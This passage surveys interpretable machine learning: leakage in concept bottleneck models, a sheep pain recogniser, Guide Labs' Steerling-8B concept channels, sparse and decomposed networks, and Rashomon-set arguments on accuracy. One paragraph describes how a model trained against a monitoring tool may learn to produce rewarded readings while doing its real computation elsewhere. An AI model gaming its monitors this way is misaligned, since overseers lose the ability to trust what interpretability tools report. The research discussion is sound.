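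A related test keeps the real labels and replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the model was using information in its own values other than the concepts they are named for. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, while the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues leaked strongly. Its combiner uses small differences between continuous values as information about the class. This fits the "linearity problem" that Tapli and colleagues described, in which a combiner can recover the original network's answers whatever the concepts are called.

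### A system for recognising pain in sheep

A September 2026 study of sheep found both a bypass and misnamed concepts in one application. Vets can judge a sheep's pain from its face using a scale that describes the eyes, ears and nose. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a model that compared each part of the face with phrases from this scale, such as "ears rotated backward". The model added the result to what its network had computed from the photo, then predicted no, moderate or severe pain.

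The model's explanations looked convincing. They named clinical signs in fluent sentences and showed the attention weight from each part of the face to each phrase. But removing one phrase at a time changed the scores behind the answer, which were typically between 1 and 10, by about 0.0001. The photo already contained enough information for the task, so the model could learn it without using the phrases.

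Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore removed the bypass. The network now scores eight named states, such as "ear flat" and "eye partly closed", and a weighted sum of those scores gives the answer. They measured the effect with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.578 to 0.524, compared with 0.609 for a simpler network without explanations. These differences are about as large as the variation between test runs, which is unsurprising with only 484 photos, 24 of them showing severe pain.

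Their most informative experiment kept the new design but trained the model without labels for the eight states. Kappa stayed almost the same, at 0.528, while the accuracy of the concepts fell from 80 to 11 per cent. The answer still depended on eight numbers with clinical names, but the names were wrong. A bottleneck forces a model to use its concepts but does not ensure that they match their names.

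Even with the labels, one feature's name was badly wrong. "Nose extended-V" is the scale's sign of severe tension and occurred only once among 1,941 labelled parts. In twelve test photos, the model reported it for six of eleven noses, none of which had it, and each time counted it as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The detector had apparently learned some other property shared by sheep that are not in pain. The mistake was easy to find, because a vet who reads that a tense nose indicates comfort will know something is wrong.

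The 80 per cent figure for concept accuracy is also misleading, but in the opposite direction. A program that always named the most common state would score 87 per cent, but it would never detect a rotated ear, a sign of pain found in only 9 per cent of the labelled ears. The model detected 52.5 per cent of rotated ears.

### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to turn every score into a yes or a no before it reaches the combiner. Both red-winged species would then get a 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information. But, as with thresholds in rules, it can make a faint red patch and a bright red wing identical. In the CUB audit, with the original labels, rounding an ordinary bottleneck's scores lowered the accuracy of species predictions made from them by 5 points.

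Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Parisini and colleagues hold that such models cannot leak if the detectors and the combiner learn separately, and their leakage scores for these models were close to zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that leakage still happens with yes-or-no concepts, though it is weaker. With the species labels in the CUB audit, rounding removed less than 1 point. Each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so a network that recognises the species can output the whole combination. Parisini's measures cannot detect this, because they use the labels as ground truth, and these labels already identify the species.

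Restricting each detector to a small area partly solves that problem, but detectors for shape or pattern may need a larger area. The sheep study found a similar trade-off. When its network shared information between the eyes, ears and nose, kappa rose from 0.446 to 0.524, but concept accuracy fell from 91 to 80 per cent because the score for an eye partly reflected the rest of the face.

Engineers can train each detector separately on isolated parts, as Segerie and Gédéon did with their flower recogniser, but this requires labelled parts and may lower accuracy on real photos. Separate training also fails if the labels are poor. For example, a tail detector trained on whole photos with species labels can still learn to use the head.

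The last remedy is to accept that the concepts are incomplete and add unnamed units beside them to carry the missing information. Engineers label the contribution of these units as a residual. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats such side channels as a legitimate exception to its definition of leakage. The residual leaves part of the decision unexplained, and training has to keep that part small.

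### The case for harmless leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. People rarely have a complete list of concepts, and a model restricted to an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the missing information and leaves the information about each concept where people can change it. To encourage benign leakage, the paper's training method also penalises errors the model makes after all its concepts have been corrected.

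He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, against 47.6 per cent for a leak-free bottleneck. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well. He then compared their five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two leak-free models trained from different random starts.

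This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its answers. Comparing the largest weights would not show whether 500 small contributions together outweigh five large ones.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty. Espinosa Zarlenga's training method prepares a model for having every concept corrected, but real users correct only a few. Suppose the detector usually misses the red wings of one species, and the combiner has learned to recognise that species from a low "red wing" score together with a certain pattern in the unnamed units. Correcting the score creates a combination that never occurred in training. The researchers prove that a correction can do any amount of harm even when a model is arbitrarily close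 to meeting both conditions for benign leakage.

They then corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time in many random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's method, 91.2 per cent of these sequences at some point raised the model's average error above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. The harm was usually slight, and the penalty cut its average peak by 93 per cent. Even so, a user could not assume that every true correction would help.

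### Whether a leaking model gives reasons

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) separates leakage about the answer, which can be useful if designers control it, from leakage between concepts, which it considers always undesirable. The distinction is reasonable because a declared side channel can carry extra information about the bird's species without changing what "red wing" means. If the score for "red wing" also depends on the beak, however, its name is wrong wherever the score is used.

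A leaking model can still give partial reasons, because it can be causally faithful even when its scores do not measure what their names describe. How much this mismatch matters varies by decision. An engineer can check a single decision by replacing each score with the value a person would give and recomputing the answer. For the daisy with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the plain weighted sum is 1.9. Replacing each score with 1 raises the sum to 2.5 and the answer is still "flower", so petals, disk and leaves are enough to justify it. For a bird of species A, the same check changes the answer, so the red wing was not the reason for the original answer.

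The check cannot expose a tail detector that relies on the head, because its score will be right on an ordinary photo. Finding that fault requires collecting or making photos that break the usual link between head and tail, such as a bird with its tail hidden or one species' head on another's body.

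## Language models that pass their predictions through named concepts

Most of the systems described so far choose from a fairly short list of answers, such as 200 bird species. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 and may be writing about anything, so no expert could list every concept it needs. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token, with higher logits making tokens more probable. To give the model external features, designers have to place them between the text it reads and these scores.

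### Earlier attempts

*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, made a very small change. It replaced the fixed function inside a language model's neurons with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

The softmax converts a layer's values into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest value. Each neuron's value is then multiplied by its share. If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the rest have 0, its output is about 3.8. If all four have the value 4, each outputs only 1. Spreading a feature over several neurons weakens it, so the feature is more likely to get its own neuron during training. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear meaning for about 60 per cent of the neurons, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

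The new models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but only with an extra step that rescales each layer's output. That step can enlarge weak activations again, so a model can still store features as faint patterns across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues warned that they might have made some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply.

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that stores several vectors, called senses, for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, the model takes a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far, and a transformer computes the weights from the context. Each sense always favours the same next words, so people can list those words and edit the sense. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million. But the senses have no names until somebody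 studies them, and the transformer that computes their weights remains opaque.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added a layer of labelled concepts to an existing language model, alongside unlabelled units that carry the other information the text needs. They trained the unlabelled units to hold no information about the labelled concepts, because otherwise the model could ignore a change to a concept. Their concept lists were short, and for a collection of news articles consisted of categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Guide Labs considers these categories far too narrow for a general language model.

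### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B has 8 billion weights and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced its release in February, describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to concepts and to training data. Because nobody had a suitable list of concepts, the company first built Atlas, a system that creates the list and labels the training text in three stages:

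1. **Tagging.** Atlas cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 to 256 tokens long. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, writes short tags for each chunk. For a passage on finding rare Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "how-to" and "neutral". This stage produced 14 million different tags.
2. **Merging.** Atlas groups similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discards about 17,000 that a language model judges incoherent. The language model names the others, and Atlas merges near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remain. The company added around 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment.
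3. **Annotation.** A much smaller model learns to assign the labels from 2.3 million chunks, then labels the whole training collection of about 11 billion chunks.

A language model checked the labels by rating how relevant each was to its chunk from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak connection and 3 a moderate one. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50, but the third-stage labels averaged 2.94 on new chunks. Steerling-8B learned from third-stage labels, so a typical label named something moderately relevant to the passage rather than its main subject. People gave somewhat higher ratings than the language model on small samples from the first two stages.

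The company also tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept, without seeing its name. They recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of their responses and found the list incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The ratings are good evidence that a language model can name groups of words as well as people can. The evidence about the full list is weaker, because the second test covered one concept in a thousand and many word lists in the first had no clear theme.

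### Splitting a token's score

Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked tokens, and it generates text the same way. It starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them step by step, beginning with the token it predicts most confidently, then moves on to the next block.

For every position, a transformer with 32 layers computes a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary model multiplies *h* by a list of weights for each token, *W*ᵧ, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three channels:

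*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from Atlas. The 101,196 unknown concepts are directions that the model learns during training, without names assigned in advance. Each concept has a fixed vector and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. Each channel, known or unknown, is the sum of its concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The residual is what remains of *h* after subtracting both channels.

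The last step is only a weighted sum, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit of token *y* = Σ activation × (concept vector · *W*ᵧ) + residual · *W*ᵧ

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position, so the sum has no more than 161 terms.

Suppose the model must complete "The daisy opened its white …", and the two leading candidates are "petals" and "leaves". The numbers in this table are invented.

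| Channel | Activation | "petals" | "leaves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "flowering plants" | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 |
| Known: "gardening advice" | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Unknown concept 51,207 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 |
| Residual | – | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Logit** | | **5.2** | **3.8** |

The difference of 1.4 makes "petals" about four times as probable as "leaves". The named concepts supply 4.0 of the 5.2 points for "petals", but they don't explain why the model preferred it, because they supply even more points for "leaves". Without the unknown concept and the residual, the model would have predicted "leaves".

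Real cases of this kind are probably common, because most Atlas concepts are topics. A topic such as "flowering plants" raises the scores of many related words together. It can explain why the model is writing about flowers, but it lacks the grammatical information needed to choose between "petal" and "petals", or between "the" and "a".

### Training the channels

The split is exact whatever the concepts are, because the residual makes up any difference. Its value therefore depends on training, which combines four losses:

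- The **language loss** measures how well the model restores hidden tokens.
- The **concept loss** compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels.
- The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to account for the part of *h* that the correct known concepts leave over.
- The **independence loss** penalises correlations between the known and unknown channels, so that the two do not duplicate each other.

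The concept loss has to cope with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't show which words express the concept. It therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − ∏ (1 − activation at each hidden token)

If three hidden tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high activation anywhere in the chunk is enough to satisfy a label.

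Two further measures are meant to keep the model from bypassing its named concepts. Training randomly drops part of the residual, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, so the model cannot depend on it. Training also sometimes replaces the model's activations with the correct labels, which limits leakage. When Guide Labs phased out this replacement early in a trial with a smaller model, the model's language ability did not suffer, but the match between concepts and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. The language loss alone does little to keep a concept's meaning close to its name.

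### Editing a concept

The simplest way to edit a concept is to change its activation in the final sum. If an engineer sets "flowering plants" to 0 in the example, both logits fall by 3.6, so "petals" stays ahead of "leaves". The engineer has to hold the residual fixed, because recomputing it as the remainder of *h* would cancel the edit.

Steering a model means pushing its writing towards or away from a concept. Steerling-8B's main steering method acts earlier in the computation, adding the concept's vector to the transformer's activations at every masked position from a chosen layer onwards. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that restricting the change to masked positions makes it fade as the text fills in, which protects the quality of the writing. People can also combine several concepts. Because the added vector passes through the transformer's remaining layers,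 the exact sum no longer predicts how each logit will change.

Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress it lowers the scores of words that match the concept, but it also raises the scores of words whose vectors point the opposite way. When the company subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The final method lowers only the scores of matching words.

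The company tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
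| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. Pretraining had not included added vectors, so the edit failed the validity condition. The company then added short phases of training that inserted concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and writing words typical of it. This helped, but steering still only matched what describing the concept in the prompt had achieved before. Even a concept with a correct name and an exact place in the sum may therefore not be a reliable control unless the model is also trained to respond to it.

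### The cost at larger sizes

To find out whether the concepts make a model weaker, Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary models that write from left to right and models that fill in blanks, each with and without concepts. The transformers ranged from about 10 million to more than 5 billion weights. For each of four computing budgets, the researchers found the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to show how that loss falls as the budget grows:

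lowest loss ∝ compute^*α*

A more negative *α* means faster improvement. Adding concepts changed it from −0.060 to −0.070 in the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the others. The models with concepts improved slightly faster, probably because the concept list holds back the smallest models most. It accounts for about 89 per cent of all weights in a model with a 10-million-weight transformer, but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The company concludes that adding concepts carries a small penalty that stays the same as models grow.

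An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained pairs of models at three sizes and found that the two models in each pair had almost the same benchmark scores throughout training. They called interpretability a "fixed tax".

The evidence that the performance penalty from using concepts doesn't grow with training compute is fairly good within the range tested. The company describes that range as three orders of magnitude, but the training runs it lists for models with concepts used from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many operations as the largest of them. A curve fitted to the small models predicted that its loss would be 2.61, and it was 2.72, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly 10 per cent less probability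 than predicted. That is close for so large an extrapolation, but it doesn't show that an 8-billion-weight model without concepts would have been only slightly better. Testing that would require training such a model on the same data.

The company instead compares Steerling-8B with other organisations' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation.

| Model | Base model, average of 7 benchmarks | After instruction training, average of 6 |
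|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The company's figure of "approximately 10%" below its peers is relative to the six other base models' average of 57.8 per cent. The gap to the best of them, OLMo 2, is almost 16 percentage points. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B scores about 26 per cent below the average of its peers. These peers all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores don't show how the design would compare with the strongest models of 2026.

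Some of the gap has little to do with concepts. For the second half of pretraining, the schedule hid more than half the tokens on average, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with better settings raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. These faults are so large that the comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves lower the scores.

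### Whether larger models are easier to read

The same experiments measured how well the concepts worked. The table gives the results for Steerling-8B at three stages.

| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown channels (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
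| Share of the logit from concepts, known and unknown | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favours (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved as the small models grew. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected the concepts better and kept the two channels more distinct, while more training text brought concepts closer to the meaning of their names. The company suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, and that more text clarifies what each one means. No single split of the training budget between the two was best for all four measures.

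This result runs against the common expectation that larger models must be harder to read, but it applies only to the concept channels, not to the transformer that feeds them. For Steerling-8B, the forecasts of overlap between channels were less consistent than those of the loss. The measured overlap was 1.55, where lower is better. A curve based on total compute had predicted 2.16, while a more detailed formula that treats size and data separately had predicted 0.62.

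The concept loss is the least informative of the four. Atlas gave each test chunk about eight of 33,732 possible labels, so nearly every correct answer is "absent". A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023, which rounds to the same 0.002. The release post reports a better measure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent, which shows that the model does detect its named concepts, at least as Atlas labels them. If one passage has a given concept and another does not, the model gives the first a higher activation about 96 times in 100.

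### What the split leaves closed

In the final model, concepts contribute 87.6 per cent of a logit by magnitude, and the residual contributes 12.4 per cent. The concept figure includes both known and unknown concepts, and the company does not report the share from known concepts alone. That share could be much lower, because up to 128 unknown concepts can be active at a position, compared with 32 known ones. People can name an unknown concept only afterwards, from the words it makes more likely, so its name is as uncertain as that of a sparse autoencoder feature.

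The residual also means that Steerling-8B is not a true bottleneck. Its three channels always add up to *h*, which is what the transformer would have passed to the last step without any concepts. If the concept detector labelled a text about daisies as one about tax law, the residual would offset the error and the predicted next word would be the same. The named concepts describe part of *h*, and they change the output only if somebody edits them.

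Ismail and colleagues described an earlier version without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. The company later compared versions with and without a residual, using a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Without the residual, the share from concepts was 100 per cent by definition, but the model's score on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with the residual. The company kept the residual. This gap is hard to reconcile with the nearly overlapping scores that Ismail and colleagues had reported, though the later test used a more compressed set of unknown concepts, which may partly explain the difference.

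Removing the residual from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to the release post. This result is better evidence than the percentages for the claim that the concept channels hold most of what the model needs. But like the percentages, it covers named and unknown concepts together. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how much the model can do with named concepts alone.

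An early comment on the release, posted under the title *Steerling-8B* on the discussion site GreaterWrong, compared the design to a sparse autoencoder placed before the last step. It objected that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts did not cause its decisions. Researchers sometimes call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because a model rewarded for how it looks to a monitoring tool may learn to produce the rewarded readings while doing its real computation elsewhere. The exact split partly addresses the objection, because changing a concept while holding the residual fixed always has the stated effect. However, information that the labels miss can still reach the output through the other two channels.

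The transformer, which holds about 96 per cent of the weights, remains as opaque as any other. The split can show that "flowering plants" had an activation of 0.9, but not how 32 layers produced that value. The company offers a partial remedy called integrated gradients, which gradually changes each input token from a mask into the real token and adds up the effect on the output or on a concept. Training included masks but not blends of mask and token, so the result is less reliable than the exact sum at the output end of the model.

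The concepts also describe what a text is about more than why the model wrote it. If a model recommends 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5, a list headed by "pharmacology", "dosage instructions" and "clinical tone" could be accurate, and a doctor would still not know why the model chose the wrong dose. The company acknowledges that its list mostly covers the content of documents and expects future lists to improve. Reasoning steps would be harder to label than topics, because Atlas finds its concepts in the text and the steps that lead to a number often do not appear there.

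### Making the weights readable instead

Other researchers try to make the transformer itself inspectable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, so people could trace them.

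The researchers chose simple tasks and removed every part of the model that a task did not need. In Python, for example, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole route from input to output, which is not possible with the concept split of Steerling-8B. On average, the set of parts needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

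The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and they struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B has at least a hundred times as many weights. The neurons of a sparse model also have no names at first. People have to work out separately how the model does each task, and closing a quotation is a much simpler task than recommending a dose.

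Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network, so it does not weaken it. The method looks for many simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. For each input, a helper network estimates which components matter. Training the decomposition involves switching off the others at random, wholly or partly, and checking that the output stays the same. A component that passes this test is part of the network's computation, whereas an entry in a sparse autoencoder describes only the activations it produces.

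Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, of Goodfire, tested a version of this in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Goodfire continued the work in 2026, targeting language models. Most of the computation goes into the search, which involves training a large set of components and running the network repeatedly with different ones switched off. Researchers then still have to find out what each component does. Steerling-8B's known concepts don't need this step because their names are fixed before training, but the names apply only at the final layer.

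## Whether inspectable parts must cost accuracy

Most of the inspectable systems described so far are less accurate than ordinary networks, although a few match them. Some researchers think this loss is unavoidable, while others blame poor designs and unfair comparisons.

### The case for an unavoidable loss

The general argument has four steps:

1. An inspectable model has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of named concepts.
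2. Every model of that form also belongs to the larger class of all possible models.
3. The best model in the larger class is therefore at least as accurate as the best one in the restricted class.
4. So the restriction can never raise the best possible accuracy, and it may lower it.

The steps are valid, but they don't show whether the loss is large, small or zero. They also concern the best model that exists, while engineers use the model that training finds from limited data.

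For concept bottlenecks, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives a more specific limit. If a system computes its concept values *c* from the photo *x* alone, then

I(*c*; *y*) ≤ I(*x*; *y*)

The concept values can't contain more information about the answer *y* than the photo does, and they often contain less.

Suppose a system has to recognise crows, ravens and gulls, which are equally common in its photos. Its only concepts are "black feathers" and "webbed feet". Crows and ravens both have black feathers and neither has webbed feet, so a combiner that receives the true values cannot tell them apart. It can get every gull right, but only half of the other birds:

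highest accuracy = 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 67 per cent

Naming the species takes 1.58 bits of information, and the two concepts provide 0.92. A more powerful combiner would not help, because it receives no information about the raven's wedge-shaped tail, even if every photo of a raven shows it clearly. Adding the concept "wedge-shaped tail" would raise the maximum accuracy to 100 per cent.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on which concepts are on the list. The ten concepts for knee X-rays caused no measurable loss, because radiologists use the same ten to decide the grade. The features people recorded in each bird photo seem to be a much poorer basis for naming the species, since the best classifier that used them was right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

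Real models can exceed this kind of ceiling through leakage. This does not violate the inequality, because we calculated the ceiling from the true concept values, and leaking scores contain more information than those values do.

### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim is about data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. She writes that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks on such data.

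One of her examples is the short rule list for predicting arrests that Tull and colleagues reproduced. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. This is a good reason to doubt that courts need COMPAS, but weaker evidence that a rule list can match the best possible model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training it on data.

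Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results:

1. The data are limited and uncertain, so many different models fit them about equally well.
2. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read.
3. An accurate, readable model therefore probably exists, though it may be hard to find.

The set is called the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model *f* in a chosen class for which

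error of *f* ≤ error of the best model + *θ*

where both errors are measured on the training data. If the best model is wrong on 20 per cent of the examples and *θ* is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, but he believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that the effect undermines this belief. It recalls a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this result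 typical, though Breiman thought it was an exception.

### How noise favours simple models

A problem is noisy if the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently after leaving prison, perhaps because only one of them finds a job. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin told Scallan that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple and complex models apart.

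A short calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and a simple one on 15 per cent. Now someone flips 20 per cent of the yes-or-no labels at random. A model is wrong about a case if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label stayed the same:

complex model: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent

simple model: 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 29 per cent

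The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3. With *θ* at 4 points, the simple model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it afterwards.

Noise also makes flexible models more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise increases the variance of the errors, which makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data. An analyst who tests a deep decision tree on held-out examples will see that it does worse than it did on the training data and switch to a shallower one. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out examples fell.

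They also counted all the nearly optimal trees of limited depth for 12 datasets while flipping up to a quarter of the labels. On average, the number of such trees rose as this label noise increased.

### Why a restriction can help

The four-step argument assumes that engineers can find the best model in each class. In practice they choose one that does well on the training examples, and a larger class gives them more chances to choose one that was merely lucky. For a class of *N* models and *n* training examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that no model's training error differs from its true error by more than

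√[(ln *N* + ln 40) / (2*n*)]

| Models in the class | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 34 points | 1.1 points |

With a thousand examples, a restricted class can produce a more accurate model even if its best member is a few points worse, because the analyst is more likely to pick a good member. This advantage almost disappears with a million examples. The bound describes the worst case, and large neural networks often do far better on new data than such formulas guarantee, but it helps explain why readable models are most competitive on small, noisy datasets.

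### What the theorems assume

These results explain how a readable and accurate model can exist, but they do not prove that it exists for a particular problem.

The easiest theorem to follow in the 2019 paper treats the simple models as a random sample from the complex class. If 1 per cent of the complex class is good, a sample of about 460 models has a 99 per cent chance of including a good one. If only 0.1 per cent is good, the sample needs about 4,600 models for the same chance. But readable models are not a random sample, and they might all lie in a part of the class where every model is poor. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their example is artificial, and that nobody can check whether the set of models that would do well on new data includes a simple one.

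Another of their theorems assumes two conditions instead of random sampling. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

Whether a simple model can come close to a complex one depends heavily on the number of inputs. In one result the paper cites, a function made of *N* constant pieces can approximate a smooth function of *d* inputs with an error of at most a constant times *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving this guaranteed error takes 4 times as many pieces for two inputs, 1,024 times as many for ten, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many for a thousand pixels. A small tree may therefore come close to a complex model of age and blood pressure, but the theorem gives no similar reason to expect a close match from a small tree over pixels.

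The link between noise and large Rashomon sets is also only partly proven. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved it for one kind of linear regression with noise added to the inputs. For noisy labels, they write, the evidence is mostly experimental. They also found that simpler classes have higher Rashomon ratios, but they compared each model with the best one in its own class. Many shallow trees may be nearly as good as the best shallow tree while all of them are worse than a deep one.

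If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy, that is good but indirect evidence of a large Rashomon set, meaning that the data allow many accurate models. An analyst can check this with little effort before searching for a readable model, though it does not guarantee that any of the accurate models is readable.

### Tables of measured variables

Rudin's argument should work best on tables, where each column already has a meaning. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a demanding test, using 51 datasets that represent real prediction tasks, selected from 1,053. The researchers ran most methods with one default setting and 200 randomly chosen ones, then combined the best versions of each method.

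The readable model in the comparison was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that usually includes interactions between some pairs of features. The main alternatives were neural networks and boosted trees. Boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method, tuned and combined | Type | Elo | Improvability |
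|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive | 1292 | 14.4% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |

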